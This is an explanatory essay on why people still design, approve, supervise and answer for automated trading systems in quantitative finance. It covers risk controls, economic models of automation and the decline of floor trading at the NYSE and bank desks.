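# Why Humans Stayed in the Loop in Quantitative Finance

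## The steps of an automated trade and where people take part

Quantitative finance uses mathematical models and computers to choose and trade investments. In the main stock, futures and currency markets, programs now do most of the work that brokers and dealers once did by voice and by hand. Professional trading without algorithms has become the exception, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator. But the automated systems still need people "in the loop" to design them, set their limits, watch them and answer for what they do.

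Virtu Financial's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, says the large New York trading firm trades more than 50,000 securities and automates each trade from the first quoted price to settlement. The firm had about 1,027 employees in February 2026, or roughly one for every fifty securities, counting non-trading staff such as lawyers. With so much of the work automated, it isn't obvious why the firm doesn't employ far fewer people.

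In algorithmic trading, a program decides the price, size or timing of orders. A quantitative (or systematic) fund also uses models to choose its positions, whereas at a discretionary fund a manager chooses them. The distinction is not strict, however. Aurum's *Quant hedge fund primer* (2023) points out that people at quantitative funds still do the research, decide on the strategy and select the data and the securities. Campbell & Company, which manages model-driven funds, warns investors in one of its trusts that they rely on the firm's "Discretion and Trading Models", according to the list of the trust's risk factors on CapEdge, a service that analyzes company filings.

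### From an idea to a position

An imaginary trade begins when a researcher at a quantitative fund suspects that stocks that rise above their highest price of the past 100 days tend to keep rising. *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work that follows into factor mining (the search for variables that predict returns), signal discovery, portfolio construction, order execution and risk management.

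First, a program backtests the rule by applying it to years of past prices and computing what it would have earned. The researcher then has to decide whether to believe the result, which is hard because a worthless rule can pass by luck. If a program tries 1,000 worthless rules, about 50 will pass a statistical test at the 5 percent level. *Towards Autonomous Formulaic Alpha Discovery* (2026), a paper on programs that write and test such rules themselves, acknowledges that full automation can multiply false discoveries as easily as useful ones. It proposes that researchers stop writing formulas and instead govern the search by stating which market mechanisms are plausible, which risks are unacceptable and how much evidence a rule needs before the fund trades on it.

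Software has also begun to take on other roles in the research team. *QRAFTI* (2026) describes a system whose programs act as a research analyst, a quantitative developer and a risk manager, although the "risk manager" only produces diagnostics and a written report, while a human one can also refuse the trade. In the systems that Hua and colleagues reviewed, programs built on language models are used mainly for signal discovery, and few carry a decision through execution and risk control.

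Suppose the rule survives, and one morning a stock at $50 passes its 100-day high. The program compares the price with the threshold and issues a signal to buy. Graham Capital's *Trend Following Primer* (2026) calls this a breakout model, one of two common ways trend-following funds generate signals. The program then sizes the position according to the stock's volatility, the size of its usual price swings. If the fund wants each holding to gain or lose about $160,000 on a typical day, and this stock typically moves 1.6 percent, or 80 cents, the program divides $160,000 by 80 cents to get 200,000 shares, worth $10 million. If the stock were twice as volatile, the result would be 100,000 shares. People chose the 100-day threshold and the $160,000 target, and they set any sector limits and stop-losses, but the program calculated the number of shares.

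### The order reaches the market

The exchange keeps an order book, a running list of traders' offers to buy or sell, with the price and quantity of each. If the highest offer to buy is $49.99 and the lowest offer to sell is $50.01, the two-cent gap is the bid-ask spread, a basic cost of trading. An order to buy 200,000 shares at once would use up the shares on offer at $50.01 and raise the price the fund pays for the rest, so an execution algorithm splits this "parent order" into hundreds of small "child orders" and spreads them over the day.

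One common design, VWAP (volume-weighted average price), trades in proportion to the market's usual volume. If 8 percent of a day's volume normally falls between 10:00 and 10:30, a program with an order for 200,000 shares buys 16,000 in that half hour. It holds back a portion for the closing auction, the single trade at the end of the day that sets a stock's official closing price. *Nine Challenges in Modern Algorithmic Trading and Controls* (Shen, 2021) reports that closing auctions in the United States and Europe already account for a tenth or more of average daily volume.

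A trader at the fund or its broker picks the algorithm and the time window. Software also helps with this step. Cost models use the order's size, the time window, the spread, and the stock's usual volume and volatility to forecast how far the order will move the price. Shen, who worked on algorithmic trading at J.P. Morgan and Barclays, reports that current models explain as little as a tenth of the variation in costs, and sometimes less. This leaves room for a trader's judgment, though traders may well be unable to predict the costs that the models miss.

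People play a larger part in trades that are poorly suited to automation. Virtu Financial employs sales traders to handle blocks (very large single orders) and whole portfolios, and its clients can still trade by voice. Many municipal bonds trade so rarely that, as Shen observes, a program lacks the recent prices it needs to estimate their value.

The other side of a child order is often a market maker, a firm that continually offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices. A market maker that sells 400 shares to the fund at $50.01 and then buys 400 from someone else at $49.99 makes $8, but it can easily lose more than that if the price rises between the two trades. Its program revises the quotes from moment to moment, and no person has to look at the trade. At the market maker Virtu Financial, people write the software, traders and risk managers watch the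 models, and staff run an operations desk around the clock, five days a week.

Much of this business is high-frequency trading, in which very fast programs try to earn a tiny amount on each of many trades. The Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* counts market making among its strategies, along with more aggressive ones that try to anticipate other people's orders. Some market makers hold a license from the exchange and must keep quoting under their contract with it. *What (If Anything) is Wrong with High-Frequency Trading?* warns against confusing them with fast traders who often act the same way but have no such duty and can leave when trading turns dangerous.

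### Risk checks and settlement

A child order must pass a risk check before it leaves the firm. RTS 6, the EU's technical standard for firms that trade by algorithm, requires limits on an order's price, value and volume, on the number of messages a system sends, and on how often a strategy may repeat without a pause. ESMA calls these limits hard blocks. A trader cannot override a hard block, and changing the limit requires a review that involves the risk and compliance departments. A soft block has a lower threshold and warns the trader, who may override it, preferably through a deliberate act such as retyping the order.

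The checks have to cover the parent order as well as its child orders. An execution program stuck in a loop could send 400-share orders all day, each harmless on its own, and buy far more than 200,000 shares. A fault of that kind crippled the American market maker Knight Capital in 2012.

A limit may take only two lines of code, but it still requires a surprising amount of human work. Shen gives the hypothetical example of a $128 million cap on any incoming parent order. Someone has to define the figure, and others have to validate and approve it. The firm must also decide who may overwrite it, whether a run of rejections reflects typing errors or bigger clients, and what to do when a client does want to trade $130 million. Shen argues that the limits themselves must operate automatically, with manual action kept for last resorts such as the kill switch, which cancels a system's orders and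 stops it trading. He adds that machine learning might also replace some of the human approvers.

After a trade, Virtu Financial's systems pass the record through a chain of accounts that reconciles trades, positions and payments until final settlement. Dealings between firms seem less automated. Man Group, a large hedge fund manager, trades about $9 trillion a year through many brokers, and FIA, a futures industry association, sees a significant opportunity to automate the resulting dealings with brokers and clearing firms.

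### Approval, supervision, responsibility

A person can take part in automated trading at three levels. Approval means agreeing to each trade, supervision means watching the system with the power to stop it, and responsibility means answering for what the system does.

On a trading floor or over the telephone, two people had to agree before there was a trade, so human approval was built in. Rauterberg and Mahoney describe how automated order matching mostly replaced this way of making contracts in the American stock markets. Even at the New York Stock Exchange, which is unusual in still having a human floor, about 80 percent of volume was electronic just before the pandemic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020).

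Some firms still require a trader to approve orders before they go out, and such a firm might argue that it is therefore not engaged in algorithmic trading. ESMA rejects this argument and considers the trading algorithmic if a program set the price, size or timing, even when a person gives the final approval.

People now mostly approve the program rather than each trade. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), in which Britain's financial regulator examined ten firms that trade with their own money, found that many algorithms needed consent from a wide range of departments before deployment. Some firms sent every change, however small, to a senior manager. Firms rolled out new algorithms slowly, and some began with small pilot trades that staff scrutinized closely. One approval may cover millions of later trades, so people give approval far less often and each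 decision matters more.

People still supervise automated trading, and the EU requires it. Both the trader in charge of an algorithm and a risk function independent of that trader must monitor it in real time. In ESMA's view, the head of the same trading desk does not qualify as an independent risk function. At Virtu Financial, some risk controls lock a strategy until a person resets it.

Responsibility has moved least of all. A firm that rents an algorithm from a supplier remains fully responsible for it, and ESMA states that no contract can transfer that responsibility. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* finds that financial regulation generally puts the legal burden on those who design and apply the algorithms. That burden often falls on a company, however, which does not by itself determine how many people the company must employ.

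### Why people might have stayed

There are six main explanations for why humans stayed in the loop, and they are hard to test because several can apply to the same employee. A risk officer who watches the screens may have real skill, fulfill a legal duty and reassure clients. Separating the explanations requires cases where one of them doesn't apply.

The most obvious reason to keep people in the loop is probably their judgment in rare events. Models rely mostly on past data, which contain little information about tail risk, the risk of rare and very large losses. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) describes machines as faster and more precise than people but less adaptable. If people stay because they are adaptable, their overrides (decisions to change or stop a model's actions) should improve results in a crisis, and most of the harm from removing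 them should occur on the worst days.

The journalist Nell Mackenzie contrasted hedge funds that switched tactics quickly as American policy changed abruptly in 2025 with those "hemmed in by algorithmic strategies". Systematic funds had lost more than 11 percent on average by the end of May, but they finished the year up 2.4 percent. That implies a gain of about 15 percent from the end of May onward, which a manager who switched the models off in May would have missed.

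If regulation were the only reason firms kept people in automated trading, they would employ only as many as the law requires, and no one where the law doesn't require it. Cryptocurrency can help test this because many of its venues have operated under lighter rules, and some firms trade both there and in more heavily regulated markets. Virtu Financial, for example, makes crypto markets on more than 75 venues and exchanges. If a firm kept human monitors for its stock trading but dropped them for crypto, that would be good evidence for this explanation.

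Liability is separate from compliance, because a firm can owe a client damages without having broken any trading rule. The firm may want a named person it can blame or dismiss. If this is the only reason for the post, the person needs no skill, and trading results would be the same without them. In that case, the firm would cut the post as soon as an insurer or a software supplier agreed to bear the loss.

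Clients may also prefer a human. Tsvetkova and colleagues cite research in which people judged machines more harshly than humans for mistakes and losses, but also work in which people trusted an algorithm's advice over another person's, though some avoided it when they felt they were losing control of the decision. If clients' trust keeps people employed, investors should accept higher fees or lower returns from funds that people run, and be slower to withdraw after a loss. Firms that trade only their own capital have no clients to reassure, so they should need fewer people for that purpose.

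Some incumbents keep their role because a rule reserves work for them. According to the Congressional Research Service, floor brokers at the New York Stock Exchange, who trade as agents for clients, have had a monopoly on the last ten minutes of trading when the floor is open. Exchange officials say that the floor reduces volatility and makes prices fairer. If the brokers remain because of this privilege, they should lose business whenever it lapses, and the market should not suffer. The floor's temporary closure in March 2020 allows a test of both predictions.

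The last explanation is complementarity, meaning that machines make the remaining human steps more valuable by taking over the routine ones. A researcher whose rule runs on thousands of stocks earns more from a good idea, and saves more by avoiding a mistake, than one who has to telephone each order to a broker. If this explanation is right, pay for the remaining human work should rise as automation spreads, jobs should shift from execution toward research and control, and people working with machines should do better than either would alone. If programs come to do the remaining steps equally well and more cheaply, automation would no longer make human work more valuable, and pay should fall.

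## What economic theory says about the tasks people keep

Most economists who study automation treat a job as a bundle of tasks. When a machine takes over some of them, the effect on the worker depends on the tasks that remain. *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor, 2015) explains that the remaining tasks can become more valuable because most work needs several inputs at once, and improving one doesn't remove the need for the others.

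One of his examples is the American bank teller. The number of cash machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 in 1995 to 400,000 in 2010, yet the number of bank tellers grew from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Cash machines had made branches cheaper to run. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers per branch fell by more than a third, but banks, helped by deregulation, increased their urban branches by more than 40 percent, which roughly offset the decline. Tellers spent less time handling cash and more time selling credit cards and loans.

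Autor doesn't think workers always gain from automation. A builder who is expert with a shovel but can't drive an excavator loses from it. Pay may also fail to rise if newcomers can easily learn the remaining tasks. When American house prices went up, so many people became real estate brokers that brokers' average earnings didn't rise. For workers to gain, customers also have to want more of the product as it gets cheaper. This probably holds for executing trades, since people trade more when trading costs less. It is more doubtful for research, because two funds that discover the same price pattern have to share the profit from it.

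Automation can also create tasks. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) distinguish a displacement effect, in which machines take tasks from workers, from a reinstatement effect, in which new tasks appear that people do better than machines. Monitoring an algorithm in real time is one such task, which didn't exist when brokers shouted their orders. In their industry data, displacement sped up and reinstatement weakened over the previous three decades, which helps explain why employment grew more slowly.

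New tasks may not protect workers forever, though. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, point out that a new job mostly recombines old mental operations. The seemingly new occupation of writing instructions for a language model, for example, consists of deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the answer and trying again. If machines can do each of those steps, a new combination of them gives people no advantage.

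### When the steps multiply

The usual formula for complementarity comes from the economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" model of 1993. The name refers to the cheap rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. If a product needs five steps, and *q* is the chance that a step goes right, then

output = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × *q*₃ × *q*₄ × *q*₅

Suppose a trading process has five steps: cleaning the data, finding a signal, sizing the position, executing the order and managing the risk. If a person does only the last step, the value of improving their work is the size of the improvement multiplied by the quality of the other four steps.

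| Quality of each of the other four steps | Person at 0.90 | Better person at 0.95 | Machine at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.590 | 0.623 | 0.650 |
| 0.99 | 0.865 | 0.913 | 0.951 |

When the other steps are at 0.90, raising the human step from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 0.033 to output. When machines raise the other steps to 0.99, the same improvement adds 0.048. If a flawless process would earn $100 million a year, a better risk manager would be worth $3.3 million a year in the first case and $4.8 million in the second. This could explain why a heavily automated firm would compete hard for a few very good people.

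But the last column shows that the same multiplication also raises the gain from replacing the person. Swapping a risk manager at 0.90 for a machine at 0.99 adds 0.059 when the other steps are poor and 0.086 when they are good. Under the O-ring model, the firm has reason to want the best possible last step, so a person keeps that step only as long as no machine does it better for the money.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add the worker's time to this model. A risk manager who splits an eight-hour day evenly among four checks can give each two hours. If software takes over three, the manager can spend the whole day on the fourth and do it better. Labor income can therefore rise while automation is partial. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that forecasts that simply add up a job's automatable tasks will overstate how many workers automation displaces. They also expect firms to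 automate tasks in groups, because the value of automating one task depends on which others the firm has automated.

The quality of work can also multiply across colleagues. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) extends Kremer's model to firms whose workers each do two tasks. In this version, a worker's improvement is worth more when the rest of the team is good, so the most skilled people end up working together. That resembles the small, highly paid teams at some quantitative funds, although the paper assumes perfect sorting by skill, and real hiring is less exact.

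AI can take over a step even when a person does it better. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026) study work as a sequence of steps, where AI can carry out several neighboring steps in an unbroken "chain". Suppose a person is slightly better than software at spotting a bad price, but the check sits between two steps that software completes in a millisecond. Handing the price to the person and back could easily cost more than the extra accuracy is worth. Demirer and colleagues find that AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighboring ones. In trading, this suggests that people will keep steps at the beginning and end, such as choosing a strategy or reviewing the day's losses, longer than steps in the middle.

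### Prediction and judgment

In earlier work with Ajay Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb divided decisions into prediction, which is using the information one has to estimate what one doesn't know, and judgment, which is working out how much each possible outcome matters. They argue that AI makes prediction cheap, so firms use more of it and need more judgment to go with it.

Suppose a monitoring program estimates a 3 percent chance that a price feed is faulty. Stopping would cost $50,000 in missed trades, while trading through a real fault would cost $2 million. The expected loss from continuing is $60,000 (3 percent of $2 million), so the firm should stop. At 2 percent, the expected loss would be $40,000, and the firm should continue. The program estimates the probability, but someone has to supply the two dollar amounts, which may include things that are hard to price, such as how angry a client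 would be or how much risk the owners are willing to take with their own money.

The boundary between prediction and judgment can move. Once a firm has recorded several hundred of its risk committee's decisions to stop or carry on, a program can learn to predict what the committee would have decided, and prediction can then replace much of the committee's judgment. Judgment is harder to replace where there are few precedents. A program can estimate what the owners want, but it can't decide that for them. This doesn't guarantee anyone a job, since owners can state their wishes without being employees.

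*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which data both improves the machines already in use and lets them take over more tasks. Even where machines eventually do everything, people's share of the tasks shrinks as a power law. If the share fell in proportion to 1/*t*, for example, it would halve each time the elapsed time doubled, so the last few percent would take very long to automate. However, when tasks complement each other, capital flows disproportionately toward the tasks with little data, because those tasks hold back the rest. Handling a crisis is the obvious example of such a task, since crises have few precedents.

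All this assumes that machines improve at a task by collecting data. A system that could reason about a new kind of crash from general knowledge, as people have to, would need fewer past crashes to learn from.

### The ironies of automation

In the O-ring example, the quality of the person's work is fixed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation can make that work worse. She was writing about process plants and aircraft rather than trading. She observed that designers often see the operator as unreliable and automate as much as possible, which leaves the operator with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate. These tend to be the rare and difficult cases.

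After years of only watching an automated process, an expert operator may lose the practice needed to take over and become a novice again. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while novices overshoot and correct. Takeovers also demand more skill than ordinary operation because they happen when something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

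Someone who takes over a system needs to know what it is currently doing as well as how it works in general. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A trader who has to rescue a failing algorithm probably won't have that time, and will have to act on very little information.

Monitoring an automatic system is no easier. Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep watching something that rarely changes for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too late.

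Bainbridge called checking a computer's decisions "an impossible task" for a person. The firm installed the computer because it decides faster and takes more into account, so the person can't repeat its calculations in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgment wasn't good enough to make the decision, it's unclear why it should be good enough to overrule the computer.

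She recommended a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice on simulators. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the training should teach general strategies. Where stopping is simple and cheap, she recommended automatic shutdown. Trading is an intermediate case because a kill switch can cancel every order at once, but the firm still owns whatever the program has already bought, and someone or something has to decide how to sell it.

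Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which almost never need a person, may require the largest investment in training the people who watch them. Her paper is a short review of studies from other industries, so it can't show how large these effects are in finance. She also thought that people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure, which is a better argument for keeping human researchers and reviewers than for keeping someone to operate the kill switch.

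### When a human supervisor is worth the cost

A simple condition puts these ideas together. Over a year, a human supervisor pays for themselves if

*p* × *L* × *c* > *w* + *f*

Here *p* is the chance of a serious fault, *L* is the loss that stopping in time would prevent, and *c* is the chance that the supervisors catch the fault in time. On the other side, *w* is the cost of employing them, and *f* is the expected cost of their stopping a system that was working properly.

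The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a firm has a 5 percent chance of a fault that would cost it $100 million, and its supervisors would catch half of such faults. The supervisors would save the firm $2.5 million on average. If the team costs $1 million and its mistaken interventions cost another $500,000, the firm is $1 million better off on average with the team than without it.

If engineers improve the system and the chance of a fault falls to 1 percent, the supervisors save only $500,000, and the firm should let them go. If they also lose practice, as Bainbridge expected, and catch only a quarter of faults, they save $250,000. Extra training might restore their skill, but it would add to *w*. A larger *L* could keep them employed. With a 1 percent chance of a fault and a one-in-four chance of catching it, the loss would have to exceed $600 million to justify keeping them.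 A firm that uses its better software to trade much larger amounts may well face a loss that large, so automation can reduce the number of faults and still leave supervision worthwhile.

The work may also become less pleasant. Bainbridge described monitoring as both very boring and very responsible. Gans (2026), in *Replaceable but Employed*, models how a capable machine can reduce the meaning people find in their work before it removes any jobs. If wages adjust fully, employers have to pay more to compensate for the lost meaning, which can make automation more attractive.

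So far the alternative to a human supervisor has been nobody. With an AI supervisor available, the person has to be better than the AI or add something to it. Let the AI catch a share *a* of faults, and let *m* be the chance that the person catches a fault *which the AI has missed*. Adding the person is worthwhile only if

*p* × *L* × (1 − *a*) × *m* > *w* + *f*

In the earlier example, with a 5 percent chance of losing $100 million, suppose the AI catches 80 percent of faults. If the person's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, the person still catches half of the remaining faults. That saves an average of $500,000 a year, against a cost of $1.5 million. The possible loss would have to exceed $300 million for the person to be worth the cost. If the person relies on the AI's own screens and tends to miss the same faults, *m*, the share of remaining faults the person catches, might be only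 10 percent, and the break-even loss would rise to $1.5 billion.

A person who performs worse than the AI on average can still be useful, but only by catching faults the AI misses. The person might catch them because they have other information, such as a telephone call from the exchange, or because people and programs fail in different ways. A second AI system, built by another company from other data, could provide some of the same independence at a lower price. The human supervisor would then have to catch faults that both systems missed, so the remaining case for a person depends a lot on whether different AI systems tend to make the same mistakes.

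*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues for a larger human role. In its model, the real limit on growth is the cost of having people verify AI's work, and unchecked work produces "counterfeit utility", results that look valuable but do damage. People therefore move into setting goals, verifying results and insuring against liability. The danger seems real, but the conclusion depends on people doing the verifying. Checking a trading program is a cognitive task, so an AI able to do every cognitive task could do it too, unless that AI shares the flaws of the system it checks or the firm has no way of knowing whether to trust its checks.

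The condition also leaves out regulation, liability and clients' trust, none of which depends on *c*.

### If AI could do all the work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what happens to work and wages once AI can do every economically valuable task, including physical ones. He assumes that a finite amount of computing power ("compute") can replicate any kind of human work, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. He doesn't assume that compute is free, so firms have to decide which work to use it for.

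He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as energy, science, logistics and decision making, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its price would rise without limit. Supplementary work, such as hospitality, crafts or the work of judges, can stay the same size while the economy grows. Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, because otherwise a fixed supply of people would hold back a growing supply of compute. Some supplementary work may remain exclusively human.

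When all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run becomes

output = *A* × (compute + the compute equivalent of all human workers)

where *A* is the output from one unit of compute. People and machines used to multiply each other's contributions, as in the O-ring example, but now their contributions simply add up. However much compute there is, another worker adds only as much as the compute needed to replace them. If a firm could rent enough computing to replicate a risk manager for $80,000 a year, it would pay a human risk manager no more than that. The same ceiling applies to supplementary work, since a firm would automate it if people asked for more. Labor's share of total income falls toward zero, though wages themselves stay positive.

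Restrepo's figures suggest that compute was still scarce when he wrote. He puts the world's capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so all the world's computers would have matched 1,000 to 100,000 brains. While compute is scarce, firms should use it where each unit saves the most in wages. Restrepo doesn't discuss finance, but his reasoning suggests that quantitative researchers could be early candidates for automation, because they are highly paid and work entirely on computers.

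In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that compute will become abundant so easily. They cite research on tasks that computer vision can already do, which found that human labor would stay cheaper for decades even if the cost of automating fell by half every year. A trading firm probably wouldn't face such a delay, because once a program works on one stock, the firm can run it on thousands.

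Restrepo calculates that total wages would end up at least as high as in an economy without AI if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. Thompson and colleagues reply that wages should be compared with today's, because workers already benefit from partial automation. They add that wages have tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks.

Korinek and Suh rank all tasks by the compute a machine needs to do them. A moving threshold separates the tasks machines can do from those that still require people. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, and automation is slow enough, wages can rise forever. If there is a limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse to what capital earns for the same work.

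Wages can collapse before every task is automated. In one example, the economy has ten times as much capital as labor and the tasks are strong complements. Wages rise until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks. Soon afterwards they fall by about 85 percent, and when the automated share reaches 91 percent, a worker earns no more than a unit of capital. The other 9 percent of tasks still require a person, but so many people are available for them that none can demand a high wage. In the model in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), labor income collapses only if the loss of human tasks outweighs the productivity gains for the remaining workers and the rest of the economy.

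These models describe whole economies, but a trading firm's staff are not interchangeable with everyone else. Korinek and Suh also consider a version in which workers have different skills. A shrinking group of "superstar" workers may then earn more and more while everyone else's pay collapses. The most talented researchers could do very well for a time, but if human skill has an upper limit, even the last of them would lose this premium.

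Physical work is a possible exception. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that human labor persists even with unlimited compute if at least one essential physical task cannot be automated at any finite cost. This matters for construction or nursing but has little bearing on the work of people who design, supervise and check trading programs.

The other exception is work that people value because a human does it. Restrepo mostly treats the "human touch" as a feature that is expensive to reproduce, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a tireless AI with the skill of the world's best were available. Thompson and colleagues answer with the example of athletes, whose struggle is part of what spectators pay to see. Athletes are a poor comparison for a firm trading for its own profit, since a dollar earned by a program is worth as much as one earned by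 a person. They are a better comparison for client advice, since investors, according to the "money doctors" theory, pay partly for someone they trust.

Korinek and Suh call work that society reserves for people although machines could do it, such as the work of priests and judges, "nostalgic jobs." Enough of these jobs could keep wages growing, but the economy would eventually give up almost all of its potential output to preserve them. They expect such jobs to become harder to defend as machines improve. Customers may also become unable to tell a person from a machine, and investors who know their adviser only through phone calls and emails could be among the first.

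## How jobs changed in trading, market making and risk management

Headcounts show which jobs shrank or grew, but not whether the people who remain do anything the programs couldn't. To find out, sociologists have sat in trading rooms and interviewed the people who run algorithms. But the sociologists see only a few firms, and traders may describe themselves as more disciplined than they are. Fieldwork is therefore better evidence of how people work with models than of how common any habit is.

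### The New York specialist

For more than a century, the New York Stock Exchange put one person at the center of trading in each stock. According to a story retold in a 2005 history by Mondo Visione, which writes about exchanges, the job began by chance in 1875. A broker named Boyd broke his leg and did business from a chair at the post where Western Union's shares traded. Other brokers began to leave their orders with him, and he took a share of the commission.

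By 2005, the exchange assigned each stock exclusively to one specialist firm. The specialist ran the auction, held other people's orders and traded with the firm's own money. The specialist's two main duties were a "negative obligation" to match customers with each other where possible rather than trade with them, and an "affirmative obligation" to trade when buyers and sellers didn't balance. If customers wanted to sell 10,000 shares near $50 and others wanted to buy only 6,000, the specialist was supposed to buy some of the remaining 4,000 so that the price wouldn't drop abruptly, but didn't have to stop it from falling.

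In return, the specialist could see the Display Book, the screen listing the orders waiting in the stock, while the public saw little more than the best prices. A specialist who knew that customers were waiting to buy 50,000 shares just below the current price could buy with little risk, because those customers would probably buy the shares if the price fell. The rules required specialists to serve customers first, but in 2004 five of the seven remaining firms agreed to pay about $240 million to settle charges that they had traded ahead of customers.

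Floor members owned the New York Stock Exchange and accepted new technology as long as it didn't affect their own position. The SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*, a history of American stock trading, describes how the exchange computerized everything around the specialist. In 1978, the exchange joined a network linking it with regional exchanges. Orders printed out on a teletype machine, and someone carried them to a specialist. Bill Lupien, who had suggested the link, recalled that the exchanges could easily have automated the last step but that the New York exchange didn't want to. A system introduced in 1984 sent small orders electronically to the specialist's post, and 15 years later it carried 90 percent of the exchange's volume, but specialists "still had to basically press the button".

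The exchange's chairman defended this approach in 1980 by pointing to the "crucial importance of human judgment". Specialists performed poorly in the crash of October 1987, when their judgment should have mattered most. The protected-privilege explanation seems to fit this period better than the rare-events one. But Catherine Kinney, later the exchange's president, recalled that officials had also realized specialists could never handle the volume needed to compete.

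Regulation eventually worked against the people on the trading floor. In 2005, an average trade in New York took 14 seconds, while electronic markets took a second or less, according to the SEC Historical Society. That year the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, adopted Regulation NMS. Traders no longer had to wait for a person to respond, because the rule let them ignore a price on any market that couldn't respond within one second.

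The exchange responded by introducing the Hybrid Market in stages from 2006. It extended automatic execution from small orders to most orders and let specialists use algorithms to post their own quotes. In 2008 the exchange turned specialists into designated market makers (DMMs), who had to quote at the best national price for part of the day. DMMs no longer saw incoming orders in advance or acted as agents for other people's orders, but they gained the right to trade on equal terms with others at the same price.

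The specialists' privilege no longer seemed to be worth much. LaBranche, once among the largest specialist firms, sold its designated market maker (DMM) business to Barclays in 2010 for $25 million. Electronic trading firms such as Citadel Securities and GTS later took over much of the DMM role. Algorithms now do most of the work specialists once did, while a small floor staff handles openings, closings and interruptions.

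### Floors, pits and bank desks

| New York Stock Exchange | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| People working on the floor | 3,000 (about 2000) | 1,500 (2010) |
| Seats, later brokers | 1,366 (before the exchange went public) | about 800 (about 2007) |
| Trades involving a specialist | 1 in 7 (about 2002) | 1 in 30 (about 2007) |
| Share of trades in its own listed stocks | 80% (2004) | 25% (mid-2008) |

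These figures come from the SEC Historical Society, Financial Planning's *NYSE Brokers Dwindle to 800* and the Los Angeles Times' *NYSE trading floor empties out as trading moves to electronic exchanges*. The NYSE had a fixed 1,366 seats, so the comparison with 800 brokers may mix two different counts. The fall in market share mostly reflects business lost to other exchanges rather than automation in New York. Those exchanges had no trading floor, however, so fewer people took part in a trade either way.

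Specialists' share of trades fell by more than three-quarters in about five years, faster than the number of people on the floor did. Many of those who stayed had less to do. Brokers entered orders on handheld computers and rarely left their stations, where the exchange had recently provided seats. David Henderson, whose family had worked at the exchange for five generations, told the Los Angeles Times that a broker could do the job from home.

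In the "flash crash" of May 2010, share prices plunged within minutes. The New York Stock Exchange stopped its computers from executing trades automatically, and people took over for about 15 minutes. Prices fell less there than on electronic markets, where shares in a few established companies briefly traded at a penny. But some experts thought the pause had made the fall across the market worse. Menachem Brenner, a finance professor and former New York trader, doubted that people were any better equipped than computers to deal with the crash.

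Futures traders lost their floors more completely. Until the 1990s they stood in "pits" and traded by shouting and hand signals. In 1998 London's pit for futures on German government bonds lost nearly all its business to an electronic exchange in Frankfurt, though London had held most of the market about a year earlier. CME Group, which owns the main Chicago exchanges, closed most of its futures pits in 2015, when they handled about 1 percent of its futures volume. Some options pits lasted longer, because options traders often want to buy and sell several contracts as a package, and packages are harder to match than single orders.

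The most famous figure on job losses is about Goldman Sachs. MIT Technology Review (2017) reported that the bank's American desk for cash equities (ordinary shares rather than derivatives) had employed 600 traders in New York at its height in 2000 and had two left. The figure came from a talk at Harvard by Marty Chavez, then the bank's deputy chief financial officer. It covers only that desk in New York, though people often repeat it as if it described all of Goldman's trading.

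It also leaves out the 200 engineers who supported the trading programs. If all 200 jobs were new, the desk shrank by about 400 people rather than 598. The same article cites the research firm Coalition's estimate that electronic trades brought in nearly 45 percent of revenue from trading shares. More than half therefore came from business that clients didn't do electronically, and two people could hardly have handled a large bank's share of it. Chavez's count probably left out other staff, such as the sales traders who talk to clients. Goldman doesn't publish staff numbers by desk, so outsiders can't check this.

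The direction of change is still clear. Chavez said that one engineer could consistently replace four traders in currency trading, and that engineers already made up about a third of Goldman's staff. Le Calvez and Cliff (2018), in *Deep Learning can Replicate Adaptive Traders in a Limit-Order-Book Financial Market*, write that within 15 years machines had replaced almost all the sales traders who executed clients' orders in markets for immediate delivery, while many people still worked in more complex trading roles. They give no count, but Cliff had designed one of the early trading algorithms, so he would have seen the change up close.

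### Where people still deal by voice

A company usually has one main class of shares, but it may have dozens of bonds with different interest rates and maturity dates, many of which don't trade on a given day. Without a recent price to consult, investors traditionally phoned dealers one at a time for quotes. Electronic platforms now let them request quotes from many dealers at once and take the best one.

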